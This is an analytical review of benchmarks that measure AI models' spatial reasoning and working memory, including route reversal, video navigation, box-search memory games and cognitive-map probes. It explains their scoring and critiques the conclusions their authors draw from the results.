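Someone who has only route knowledge can still get home by reversing the route. *TurnBack* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities. A model reads the directions for a route and writes directions for the way back. A program, PathBuilder, then traces those directions on a street map. The path counts as a return if it ends within 20 metres of the original start.

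Reversing written directions takes some care. Take this route and its reverse:

```
Out:   head north 100 m;  turn right, 200 m;  turn left, 50 m
Back:  head south 50 m;   turn right, 200 m;  turn left, 100 m
```

The return route takes the distances and turns in reverse order, with each left changed to a right and each right to a left. Its first heading is the opposite of the last heading on the way out. Reversing the directions line by line is an easy mistake, which gives "turn right, 50 m; turn left, 200 m; head south 100 m". This attaches each turn to the wrong stretch of road, so the walker ends up far from the start.

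| Model | Easy routes (average 925 m, 4.6 turns) | Medium (1,598 m, 7.8 turns) | Hard (2,032 m, 13.2 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| o3 | 12.3% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 7.6% | 0.6% |

Luo and colleagues tested 11 models in early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 14.5%. Some answers failed because they left out the compass direction for the first step, which made the rest impossible to follow.

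The scores do not establish Luo and colleagues' explanation that language models do poorly because their architecture is unsuited to geometry. A short program could reverse the directions by the rule above without any information about the city, so neither success nor failure at this task is strong evidence of whether a model has an internal map. Luo and colleagues also wrote their prompt to steer models away from swapping "left" and "right", which they consider superficial, so they may have discouraged a method that works when applied properly. PathBuilder adds further errors because it cannot rebuild every route accurately from loosely worded directions.

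A smaller experiment within the study is closer to path integration. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the rough direction of its current location from the start, using 100 routes at each level. It was wrong on 32% of the easy routes, 56% of the medium ones and 85% of the hard ones. An accuracy of 92% per turn, compounded over each route, would explain the easy result and predict errors on 48% of medium routes and 67% of hard ones. GPT-4o's performance worsened somewhat faster than that.

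Giving GPT-4o a street map along with the directions raised its return rate on 200 easy routes in Toronto from 6.4% to 43.7%. The map may have helped it picture the route, or let it check street names and bends missing from the directions. Luo and colleagues say the experiment does not show which. Newer models have no scores on this task, but GPT-5.4's near-perfect tracking of 200 written actions suggests the early-2025 results understate how well current models can use written directions.

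### Planning a route from a long video

*Mind over Space* (Zhu, Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) tested newer models on a harder version of the guided walk, using tours of simulated homes and other buildings, mostly longer than four minutes. The camera visits random points and turns a full circle at each. The model then has to write down a map of the regions, landmarks and objects, with coordinates, and plan a route between two places as a series of landmarks. The route succeeds if a simulator can follow it and it ends within one metre of the target.

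In a second condition, the researchers gave the models the correct map. "Target" in the table is how often the model placed the destination within a metre of its true position.

| Model | Own map: target | Own map: route | Correct map: target | Correct map: route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8% | 5.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.9% |
| NavMind | 48.8% | 38.0% | 49.1% | 38.9% |

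Zhu and colleagues made NavMind by training the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on more than 21,000 of these tours and plans. Its lead over much larger models shows that training on the task helps a great deal. Some of that training must have gone into learning the unusual format of coordinate axes and landmark boxes, which was new to the other models when they were tested.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is reasoning, not perception, because the models still failed most of the time when given a correct map. But the correct map more than doubled Claude's route success and more than tripled Gemini's, so the models' own maps were a large part of the problem. The remaining failures may not all come from poor reasoning either, since the map contains landmarks and objects but, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, no walls or doorways. NavMind gained almost nothing from the correct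 map, which suggests that something other than map quality limits the scores. The cause could be several objects having the same name, or errors in turning a written plan into positions.

The paper also reports that performance collapses on longer routes, but the evidence for this is thin. With the correct map, average route success fell by only 2.1 percentage points between medium and long routes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its lowest success rate on short routes, at 8.7%, compared with 15.1% on medium routes and 14.8% on long ones.

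### A kilometre through a real city

In September 2026, Mahendran, King and colleagues moved the guided walk outdoors in *KilometerVision*. They took 235 walking-tour videos from YouTube and worked out the camera's path by matching frames to Google's street photographs. The benchmark has 1,000 questions on clips of up to ten minutes, or about a kilometre of walking. Some questions concern landmarks, such as whether a place appeared in the clip and how far away it is when the clip ends. Others ask which way the camera faces at the end, whether the walker has returned to an earlier spot, which written directions or drawn route matches the walk, and how far the end is from the start in a straight line.

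Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. People scored 71.3% on a sample of the questions. With 32 frames per clip, GPT-5 scored 45%, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 38% and a Claude Opus model about 35%. All three models are older than the leading models of September 2026.

Mahendran and colleagues conclude that the models recognise places and match street signs to names on maps, but do not track their position by combining their movements (path integration). The best evidence is a pair of tasks in which the model picks the map that shows the walker's route. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.6% when the maps had street names and 18.4%, no better than guessing, when they had none. A model that had followed the shape of the walk should have recognised it on a map without names. In an easier version, where the wrong routes did not overlap the right one, Gemini improved on the maps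 with names but still struggled on those without.

The models' written reasoning also supports this conclusion. On a question about the final direction, Gemini mistook a 90-degree right turn for one of 5 to 10 degrees. The Claude model, given a labelled map to help it choose the right directions, made little use of the turns and found the answer from the street names. Mahendran and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples do not show how common such reasoning is.

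However, the models had little chance to piece together the path in the main test. They received 32 frames from a ten-minute clip, which is one every 19 seconds or about every 30 metres, and a walker can turn a corner between two frames. People watched the same clips at 30 frames per second. GPT-5's score rose from 45% to 57% when it received more frames, so sparse sampling accounts for about half of its gap to people.

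It does not explain Gemini's results. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved with 600 frames, which is one per second even for the longest clips. Adding the camera's position and direction made no significant difference to its choice of map, although that information removes the need for path integration. When the researchers gave Gemini only a map with the route drawn on it instead of the video, it picked the matching written directions 53.1% of the time, with or without street names on the map, compared with 42.2% from the video alone. Gemini could evidently read the shape of a route from a drawing to some extent, but it could not recover it from a video.

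Two of the models did better than people at spotting a return to an earlier place. They compared frames until they found a match, while people often didn't notice that they had been there before. Comparing frames doesn't require knowing the layout, and it fails when two places look alike. In one clip, Gemini mistook a distant statue for a different one at the end of the walk and gave the wrong time for the earlier visit.

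## Memory games with boxes and hidden treasure

In box-search games, the player has to keep track of what it found in each box, but doesn't have to navigate because all the boxes stay in view on one screen. The games come from a clinical test that the psychologist Barbara Sahakian and colleagues described in 1988, in a study of people with Alzheimer-type dementia and Parkinson's disease. The test measures spatial working memory, the ability to remember and work with information about places. It is now part of a set of computerized tests called the Cambridge Neuropsychological Test Automated Battery (CANTAB). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, note that researchers have also used the spatial working memory test to detect people at risk of psychosis and to study autism.

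### Playing a round

One of the boxes hides a token, and the player opens boxes one at a time until it turns up. The token then moves to a box that has not held it yet, and a new search begins. The round ends when every box has held the token once. With four boxes, a round might go like this:

| Search | Where the token could be | What the player opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any of the four | top left (empty), top right (token) |
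| 2 | top left, bottom left, bottom right | top left (empty), bottom left (token) |
| 3 | top left, bottom right | bottom right (empty), top left (token) |
| 4 | bottom right | bottom right (token) |

The player made seven openings and no mistakes. It could open the top-left box three times because that box became a possible hiding place again each time the token moved. A careful player therefore needs two lists. The first, of boxes that have held the token, grows throughout the round, while the second, of boxes found empty, restarts with every search. In search 2, returning to the top-right box would be a mistake with the first list, and opening the top-left box twice would be a mistake with the second.

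### Why the number of openings is a poor score

Suppose the token moves at random among the boxes that have not held it. If m boxes are possible, a player with perfect memory finds the token on the first, second, ... or m-th opening with equal probability, so the search takes (m + 1)/2 openings on average. The number of possible boxes falls from N to 1 over the round, and the average total is

Σ (m + 1)/2 = ½ [N(N + 1)/2 + N] = N(N + 3)/4.

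This gives 7 openings for four boxes and 22 for eight. With eight boxes, though, a player who never makes a mistake can need anywhere from 8 to 36 openings, with a standard deviation of about 4. A forgetful player with good luck can easily beat a careful one with bad luck, so counting mistakes is better than counting openings.

A player with no memory opens one of the N boxes at random each time and has a 1/N chance of finding the token per opening. On average, the player needs N openings per search and N² per round, or 64 per round for eight boxes.

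### The treasure game in SPACE

SPACE, the benchmark that Ramakrishnan and colleagues also used for guided walks, includes a version with three to seven boxes. The model sees the boxes as a picture or as an array of characters and names the one to open by its number. The program reshuffles the numbers after every turn, as in this small example:

```
first turn      second turn
0 2 0 0         0 3 0 0
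0 0 0 1         0 0 0 2
3 0 0 0         1 0 0 0
```

If the model opens box 2 on the first turn and finds it empty, that same box is numbered 3 on the second turn, and number 2 is now a box the model has never opened. A note that "2 is empty" would then mislead the model, while a note that the box in the top row, second column, is empty would still be correct. The prompt explains this and tells the model to remember boxes by their positions.

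The model wins if it finds every treasure before a time limit that depends on the number of boxes. Each model played three sets of 50 games in each presentation. The table also shows the results of the Corsi test, described below.

| Model (2024) | Treasure game, images | Treasure game, text | Corsi, images | Corsi, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7% | 82.0% | 56.5% | 97.5% |
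| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 76.7% | 68.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4V | 26.7% | 45.3% | 44.5% | 87.5% |
| Random choice | 33.8% | 33.0% | 25% | 25% |

A player with perfect memory never needs more than N(N + 1)/2 openings to finish a treasure game. If that were the time limit and the five board sizes were equally common, random play would win only about 19% of games. It actually wins a third, so the limit must usually be more generous, and a model could make several mistakes and still win. Claude's 82% is the share of games it finished in time, and the share it played without mistakes may be much lower. As with SPACE's walking tasks, there is no human score for comparison.

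In the Corsi test, named after the psychologist who introduced it in 1972, an examiner taps some of the blocks on a board and the patient repeats the taps in the same order. The SPACE version uses five to eight boxes and at least four taps. The model receives one picture or array per tap, with the tapped box highlighted. It then sees the board with a number on each box and picks the right sequence of numbers from four options.

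All the pictures are still in the input when the model gets the question, so it can find the highlighted box in each one and look up its number. Claude was nearly perfect at this from text but got only 56.5% from images. People got every question right in both formats, but their web pages contained the same material as the prompts, so they may have been able to look back too.

With images, Claude did much better than GPT-4o at the treasure game and worse at the Corsi test. If both tests measured the same spatial memory, the same model should have done better on both. Different mistakes in reading the pictures could explain the reversal, as could skills that only one test requires, such as choosing the next box.

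### Eight boxes, then twelve

Haznitrama and colleagues included a larger version in their benchmark, NeuroCognition, published in March 2026. The easy level has eight boxes and one token, and allows 64 guesses, the average number a player with no memory would need. The hard level has 12 boxes and two tokens of different colours, both hidden at the same time, possibly in the same box. Each token has to be found once in every box, for a total of 24 finds. The limit is 144 guesses.

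In the text presentation, the boxes have fixed numbers and the model answers with a number. In the image presentation, the boxes appear on a grid and the model answers with coordinates. The third presentation adds written feedback to the images, such as a message that the box at (3, 3) held no token.

The benchmark counts three types of error:

- opening a box that has already yielded every token it can hold ("illegal")
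- reopening a box found empty before any token has moved ("repeated")
- naming a box that does not exist ("no-box")

The score combines these with the number of tokens found:

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

Replies without a readable answer don't count as valid guesses, but they use up turns. A model that finds all eight tokens in 30 valid guesses, six of them errors, scores 1 × (1 − 6/30) = 0.80. A model that finds six tokens and makes 40 errors in 64 valid guesses before running out of turns scores 6/8 × (1 − 40/64) = 0.28.

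Ten models played each version three times. Eleven people also played, both from memory and with a full record of their moves on screen, which the models always had. The table gives average scores for the people and seven of the models.

| Player | Text, easy | Text, hard | Image, easy | Image, hard | Image and text, easy | Image and text, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from memory | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
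| People, with the record | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.63 | under 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
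| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Nine of the ten models made no errors on easy text. Their average number of guesses ranged from 18 to 26.7, a spread that luck can explain. Ranking models by guesses would wrongly place o4-mini, which averaged 23.7 guesses and one error per game, above Grok 4.1 Fast, which averaged 26.7 guesses but made no errors.

### What goes wrong with pictures

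Six of the ten models scored below 0.05 on easy images. Poor memory alone does not explain these scores, because a player with no memory would do better. If it opened real boxes at random 64 times, it would find the token about 8 times, open boxes that had already held it about 28 times, and open empty boxes that could still have held it about 28 times. Half of those last 28 would be repeat openings, which also count as errors, so the player would make about 42 errors. Allowing for games that run out of turns, it would score roughly 0.3.

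The six models did worse than that mostly because they failed to name a box. Grok 4.1 Fast gave coordinates where there was no box on about 51 of its 64 turns, and GLM-4.6V gave no readable answer on 63. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on hard images than on easy ones, which makes little sense for a memory test. It named places with no box about 31 times per game on the easy images and less than once per game on the hard ones.

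GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's errors look more like memory lapses. GPT-5 found all 24 tokens in every hard image game but made about 38 errors in 99 guesses, and roughly two-thirds of those errors were illegal or repeated openings. Haznitrama and colleagues class such errors as failures to track the game's state, and conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember. They point out that adding text raised GPT-5's score on the hard level from 0.631 to 0.989, even though the text added no information about the game's state that wasn't already in the images.

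The text results suggest that the two strongest models' errors with images may instead come from misreading the pictures. Both scored 1.000 on hard text, which requires the same elimination with as many boxes and tokens, so they can evidently work out where a token may still be. With images, they must also read the outcome of each opening from a picture, and one misreading can cause a series of illegal or repeated openings. For example, the picture marks a box that holds both tokens with a single token in mixed colours. A model that detects only one of the colours will treat the box as a place where the other token could still turn up.

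Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79 on hard images because it did very badly in one of its three games. The reported averages and spreads are consistent only with scores above 0.9 in two games and about 0.45 in the third, where it ran out of turns with 21 of the 24 tokens after opening exhausted boxes 59 times. A steady weakness in updating would probably have affected all three games. An early misreading that the model never corrected would produce this pattern, but the scores alone cannot confirm that explanation.

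With text added, Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 0.63 to 0.26 on the easy level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.62 to 0.48 on the hard level. Neither drop is reliable, because each average covers only three games and scores varied widely between games. The image scores are probably out of date, since the newest models in the study date from late 2025 and models have since become far better at solving mazes from images.

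Haznitrama and colleagues also report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the same conditions as people, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, and take this as a sign of human-like sensitivity. The comparison covers six conditions from the box test and four from a card-sorting test, where even a careful player usually loses points while working out the rule. Both people and models score lower on the cards, which raises the correlation. Within the six box conditions, the correlation with people who had the record is about 0.2 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, but six conditions are too few to establish much.

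### Rereading or remembering

The human players' average score rose from 0.900 when they played from memory to 0.981 with the record, and every player named forgetting as their main source of error. Remembering is therefore most of the difficulty for people, and the record removes it. Models always play with the record, so a perfect score does not show that a model has held anything in memory between turns. SPACE has the same limitation, because earlier turns stay in the conversation. ActSpace-Bench comes closer to testing retention, because it removes older photographs as the model explores.

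Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that working memory involves both maintaining and manipulating information, and that the record takes over only the maintenance. The model still has to select the relevant entries, update its conclusions when a token moves, and act on them.

The weaker models' results on hard text support this defence. Qwen3-VL-235B opened exhausted boxes about 19 times per game, although the record showed that those boxes had already yielded both tokens. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when 54 open models had to repeat lists of digits that remained in view. On nine-digit lists, the models averaged 75%, while people, who had to remember the digits, averaged 33%. On reversing just three digits, the models averaged 61% and people 96%. Copying from a record and reorganising it are clearly different skills. Most of these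 models answered without reasoning first, which makes reversal much harder. Hou and colleagues write that, with the history visible, their scores "are not capacity estimates".

The models in NeuroCognition may not have had to work out the state of the game from the raw record each time. The prompt asked for a very short summary after the reasoning on every turn. In one printed example, the summary lists the boxes that could still hold a token and the one to open next. If the conversation kept these summaries, the model could update its latest list instead of going back through all its moves. Haznitrama and colleagues had decided against passing a summary from turn to turn because the model would then not have to track the game itself. That objection applies to a summary written by the program, but if the model had to write its own and the program deleted everything else, the game would test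 both updating and retention. A mistake in the summary would then carry over to later turns, as a lapse of memory does in people.

In a further experiment, the program supplied notes listing which boxes had held each token and which the model had opened. The average effect on eight models was not statistically significant, as Haznitrama and colleagues had expected, because the record already contained the information. But three of the models had almost no room to improve, having scored above 0.97 on hard text without the notes, while three others improved. GLM-4.5V rose from 0.54 to 0.85, GLM-4.6V from 0.57 to 0.80 and o4-mini from 0.81 to 0.94. Those gains suggest that the weaker models had struggled partly with extracting the state from the record, though with only three games per model, chance could explain much of the improvement. The notes were also hard to read, and one model spent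 part of its reasoning deciding whether "Opened boxes: 12" meant 12 boxes or box number 12.

### A list is enough

Even a version that forced the model to remember would not necessarily test for an internal map. In NeuroCognition's text presentation, the boxes are numbered from 1 to 8 or 12 and keep their numbers. The model can play perfectly using the two lists described earlier, and the prompt doesn't need to include any box's location. The perfect text scores therefore provide no evidence of spatial memory.

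SPACE's reshuffled numbers are an improvement because the model has to connect each number to a position on every turn. But the position serves only as a permanent name for the box. The model can write "row 0, column 1: empty" and look up that entry later without knowing the box's direction or distance from any other box. The same strategy would work with colours if the program gave each box its own colour and moved the boxes around instead. An internal map, as defined at the start, represents where things lie relative to one another, and no move in the game depends on that. Rotating the whole board between turns would make relative positions matter, since the model would have to recognise each box by its place in the pattern.

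Some human participants in NeuroCognition also used lists, numbering the boxes in the image version themselves instead of remembering positions. Those who described a plan of this sort tended to do better. Vision-language models may do something similar with pictures in general. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) describes a test in which models had to remember which number went with which picture. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Qwen-VL-Max did well with pictures of things that have names, such as a chair or a fish. With 20 abstract figures, they scored 81%, 43% and 55%, respectively. The study concludes that models rely on names more than on visual patterns, which fits the results of Claude 3.7 and Qwen-VL-Max better than those of GPT-4.1.

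*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses positions on a grid but tests memory for their order in time. The model receives a series of grids, each with an X in one cell, and has to say for each grid whether the X is in the same cell as it was one, two or three grids earlier. Small Qwen and Llama models did better with text grids than with image grids, and with images they were often close to guessing at two or three steps back.

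When asked for the position of the X on a single 7×7 grid, the text-only Qwen model was right 55% of the time, while the vision-language version was right 80.5% of the time from images. The better memory scores with text therefore can't come from locating the X more accurately. One likely explanation is that two text grids with the X in the same cell are identical strings of characters, so a model can match them without locating the X.

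Liang and colleagues also found that the models often did a different task from the one in the instructions. The models' preference for answering "match" most closely tracked repeats of the immediately preceding position, even when the instructions asked about two or three steps back. A low score at three steps back therefore doesn't mean that the model had lost the position from three grids ago, which was still in its input. The models had to answer with a single symbol and no reasoning, and the largest had about 32 billion parameters, so larger models that can write out the sequence first may not make the same mistake.

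## Asking a model to write down its map while it explores

No move in the box games depends on where one box lies relative to another. *Theory of Space*, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, almost exclusively tests whether a model knows such relative positions. The model explores a few rooms only to learn their layout, then answers questions about it. The researchers can also ask it to write down where everything is at each step, so they can see when its map goes wrong.

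### Three rooms and twelve objects

A program lays out three connected rooms of 6×6 cells and puts four objects in each. Every object has whole-number coordinates and faces north, east, south or west. The model is given the number of rooms and the names of the objects in advance, but it starts at a random spot and sees only a 90-degree view of the room it is in. From a doorway it can see into both rooms. It can turn, look, and go to anything in view. Exploration ends after 20 steps, or sooner if the model stops early.

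Each of the 100 layouts comes in two versions. In the text version, when the model looks, it gets rough labels such as "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means up to two cells away and "mid" means more than two and up to four. In the image version, it gets a rendered picture of the same view, along with reference pictures that show what one cell of distance looks like and which side of each object is the front.

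There are nine kinds of question. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, after it explored on its own.

| Task | What the model must work out | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Compass direction and distance from one object to another | 78.0% | 56.3% |
| Perspective taking | Where an object would appear to someone standing at another object and facing the way it faces | 79.2% | 36.7% |
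| Perspective decision | At which object someone must be standing to see a given view | 90.6% | 68.2% |
| Action to view | What comes into view after a series of moves | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| View to action | Which moves lead to a given view | 76.3% | 54.0% |
| Coordinates | The position of every object on a list | 81.0% | 63.5% |
| Mental rotation | The order in which objects pass straight ahead during a full turn | 94.0% | 73.0% |
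| Location to view | What someone sees from given coordinates | 83.3% | 65.4% |
| View to location | The coordinates from which someone has a given view | 76.2% | 52.2% |

Zhang and colleagues class the first five as route knowledge and the other four as survey knowledge. The division is loose, since a remembered sequence of turns does not directly give the compass direction between two objects. They also report no chance baseline. A random guess at a compass direction is right one time in eight, and several tasks give half credit for getting only the direction or only the distance right. The lowest scores, around 15%, may therefore be close to guessing.

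### How much a look rules out

A model that never looked in the right corner cannot answer questions about it. To measure this separately in the text version, a program works out from the observations which cells each object could still occupy. The information-gain score is

E = 1 − (log₂ C₁ + log₂ C₂ + … + log₂ C_N) / (N × log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of cells an object could occupy at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of cells still possible for object i. The program uses a 20×20 map, so M is 400. The score is 0 when the agent has learned nothing and 1 when each object has only one possible cell left.

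Take a case with two objects, a lamp and a chair. The logarithm of 400 is about 8.64, so the bottom of the fraction is 17.29. The agent stands at (0,0), faces north and sees the lamp "front, near". "Front" means straight ahead, so the lamp is at (0,1) or (0,2). Ignoring what the look rules out about the chair, which isn't in view, the score is

1 − (1 + 8.64)/17.29 = 0.44.

The agent turns to face east and sees the chair "front-right, mid". This label covers angles between 22.5 and 45 degrees to the right, which leaves (2,−1) and (3,−2). The score is now

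1 − (1 + 1)/17.29 = 0.88.

After two looks, the score is already 88% of the maximum, although neither object's position is certain. A small difference near the top of the scale can therefore matter a good deal. The program also rules out possibilities for the model, so the score measures the evidence the model collected, whether or not the model understood it.

GPT-5.2 collected evidence quickly at first, then slowed down and finished with less than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It often headed for a new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room half explored, while Gemini tended to turn all the way round before moving on. Despite collecting less evidence than Claude, GPT-5.2 answered more questions correctly.

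### Exploring for oneself and following a script

Two scripted explorers provide the comparison. Scout turns a full circle where it starts, then does the same in each further room, which takes about nine steps. Strategist begins the same way but then tracks the cells each object could occupy. It picks the object with the most possible cells, moves to wherever a look would narrow them down best, and repeats this until every position is certain. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the complete record of Scout's observations in the image version and Strategist's in the text version, and asked the same kinds of question.

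| Model | Images, script | Images, own exploration | Text, script | Text, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 46.0% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1% | 29.6% | 73.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.9% | 21.3% | 45.6% | 36.8% |
| InternVL-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 37.4% | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.7% | 14.4% | 23.4% | 16.8% |
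| People | not tested | 96.4% | not tested | 86.7% |

Every model did worse when it explored for itself than when it answered from a script's record. The 18-point gap for GPT-5.2 in text overstates the problem because Strategist keeps looking until nothing is in doubt. When the model answered from Scout's shorter text record, it scored 83.9%, so about a third of the gap came from Strategist's thoroughness. The other 12 points remain even though GPT-5.2 took 11.4 steps on average, slightly more than Scout. Gemini scored about the same with either script's record.

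Some of the remaining gap may come from having to choose a move after each observation, rather than from where the model looked. A model that follows a script doesn't make these choices, because it receives a finished record. Giving an exploring model its own observations back as a finished record would show how much this matters, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

With images, the gap widens for both leading models as the number of rooms grows. In text, it widens for GPT-5.2, from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four, but shrinks for Gemini, from 6.1 points to 3.5, contrary to the paper's claim that it widens for both.

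The result also depends on the standard of comparison. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test in simulated homes, models did much better when they explored than when they received views passively, and random extra views often added noise. This doesn't contradict the result, because Scout and Strategist explore well and so set a higher standard than random views. The strongest models that Liu and colleagues tested in real rooms likewise fell between a random walk and the ideal route.

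The human scores come from three people, who explored five scenes in each version. That is enough to show that people do much better than Gemini with images, where the gap is 39 points, but not that they do better in text, where it is five points. People scored higher with images than with text, while every model scored higher with text. With protractors and compasses, people scored 99% in both versions.

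### Scoring the written map

To follow the map as it develops, the researchers ask for two maps at each step. The global map lists the coordinates and heading of every object seen so far, with the starting position as the origin. The local map lists only the objects now in view, measured from where the agent is standing. A program scores them in several ways:

- Perception is the accuracy of the local map for objects that have just come into view for the first time.
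- Self-tracking is the accuracy of the agent's own position and heading, which the program infers from the global map.
- Stability is how often an object's entry on the global map is no worse than it was one step earlier.
- Correctness is the accuracy of the final global map, averaged over positions, headings and the compass directions between pairs of objects.

For positions, the score is

(K/N) × e^(−error/L)

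where K of the N objects are on the map, "error" is the typical distance between an object's written and true positions, and L is the typical distance of the objects from the origin. (Both are root-mean-square averages.) If two objects lie at (3,4) and (0,5), each is five cells from the origin, so L is 5. A map that puts both of them one cell off scores e^(−0.2), or 82%. A map that has one of them exactly right and omits the other scores 50%.

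| Score | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, overall | 80.0% | 32.2% | 81.4% | 52.1% |
| Final headings | 91.0% | 20.2% | 92.5% | 32.2% |
| Final positions | 75.1% | 42.0% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| Headings at first sight | 100% | 33.5% | 99.9% | 43.8% |
| Positions at first sight | 86.8% | 72.4% | 88.2% | 68.5% |
| Stability of positions | 67.6% | 56.4% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
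| Own heading | 98.0% | 93.3% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Own position | 86.7% | 64.7% | 85.2% | 73.9% |

Both models finish with good maps when they explore through text, but with images they get most headings wrong from the start. GPT-5.2 gets a third of them right when an object first comes into view, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it has little correct information about headings to lose. This also explains why perspective taking, which depends on which way an object faces, is Gemini's worst task with images.

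GPT-5.2's position errors with images look more like a failure of memory. Its position score falls from 72.4% when it first sees objects to 42.0% on the final map. If no objects were missing, 42% would correspond to a typical error of about 87% of L, which would make the map nearly useless for directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often gets a fact right and later overwrites it. Gemini's score falls much less, from 68.5% to 62.5%.

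Part of GPT-5.2's drop could come from converting between the two maps. A model may correctly locate a lamp two cells ahead but misplace it on the global map because its estimate of its own position is wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that self-tracking does not appear to be a main bottleneck. That is fair for headings, but GPT-5.2 scores only 64.7% on its own position with images. An abstract of the same project under another title, *What Lies Beyond the View?*, lists errors in updating the agent's own movement among the common failures.

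The stability score is weaker evidence of overwriting than it looks, because a low score may also mean that the model had no stored fact and made a fresh estimate. A model that stored no map and worked out a new one from the record at every step, with random errors of the same average size each time, would do worse on the later of two attempts about half the time. It would score about 50% for stability, or somewhat more because the program counts ties as stable. GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% with images, which is not far above that.

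A further probe concerns what the model has not seen. The researchers show it an empty plan of the rooms with some marked points and ask which ones it has yet to observe. They score the answer by F1, which combines the share of the chosen points that are correct (precision) with the share of the correct points that the model chose (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini scored 79.2% in text and 70.2% with images, and GPT-5.2 scored 64.5% and 53.7%. The paper gives no baseline for these scores. If half of the marked points were unseen, a model that chose every point would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been very poor at identifying which places it had missed, which would fit its tendency to leave rooms half explored.

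### Moving things while the model isn't looking

In the last part of the benchmark, the program secretly moves or turns four objects after the model has finished exploring. The model keeps its record of the first visit, explores again and reports what has changed. Psychologists use a similar set-up with children, in which someone moves an object while another person is out of the room.

If a model now puts a moved object in the wrong place, the error may be random or it may lean towards the old position. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues define a measure of belief inertia. Let b_old be where the model placed the object before the move, b_new where it places it afterwards, and g_new where the object really is now. Then

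v = b_old − g_new  (from the true position to the old belief)

e = b_new − g_new  (from the true position to the new belief)

inertia = cos(angle between e and v) × exp(−|b_new − b_old|² / 2σ²)

The cosine is 1 if the new error points directly towards the old belief, 0 if it points sideways and −1 if it points directly away. The second factor reduces the result when the new belief is far from the old one. The distance σ is the model's typical error on objects that did not move. A larger σ brings the second factor closer to 1, so the same error towards the old place counts for more when the model is less precise.

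Suppose a model placed a lamp at (2,2), the program moved the lamp to (6,2), and σ is 2 cells.

| New answer | Inertia | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 1.00 | The answer has not changed |
| (3,2) | 0.88 | It has moved one cell and still errs towards the old place |
| (5,2) | 0.32 | It errs towards the old place but has moved most of the way |
| (6,3) | 0 | The error is sideways |
| (7,2) | −0.04 | The error is away from the old place |

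Zhang and colleagues expect random errors to average out to about zero, but the second factor gives more weight to errors towards the old place. For example, the answers (5,2) and (7,2) are equally wrong in opposite directions, yet their average inertia is 0.14. For headings, the measure is simply how often the model gives a turned object the same heading as before.

| Result | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
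|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding moved objects (F1) | 98.4% | 68.0% | 98.8% | 82.5% |
| Finding turned objects (F1) | 97.9% | 14.3% | 98.7% | 23.9% |
| Steps taken after seeing the last changed object | 0.55 | 6.20 | 0.18 | 3.23 |
| Inertia of positions | 12.5% | 34.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Keeping the old heading | 5.5% | 68.9% | 7.9% | 51.1% |

In text, both models find nearly every change, stop almost as soon as they see the last one, and rarely keep an old heading. They can evidently revise what they wrote earlier when the new evidence is easy to read. With images, GPT-5.2 keeps the old heading 68.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure to overwrite old beliefs despite new evidence.

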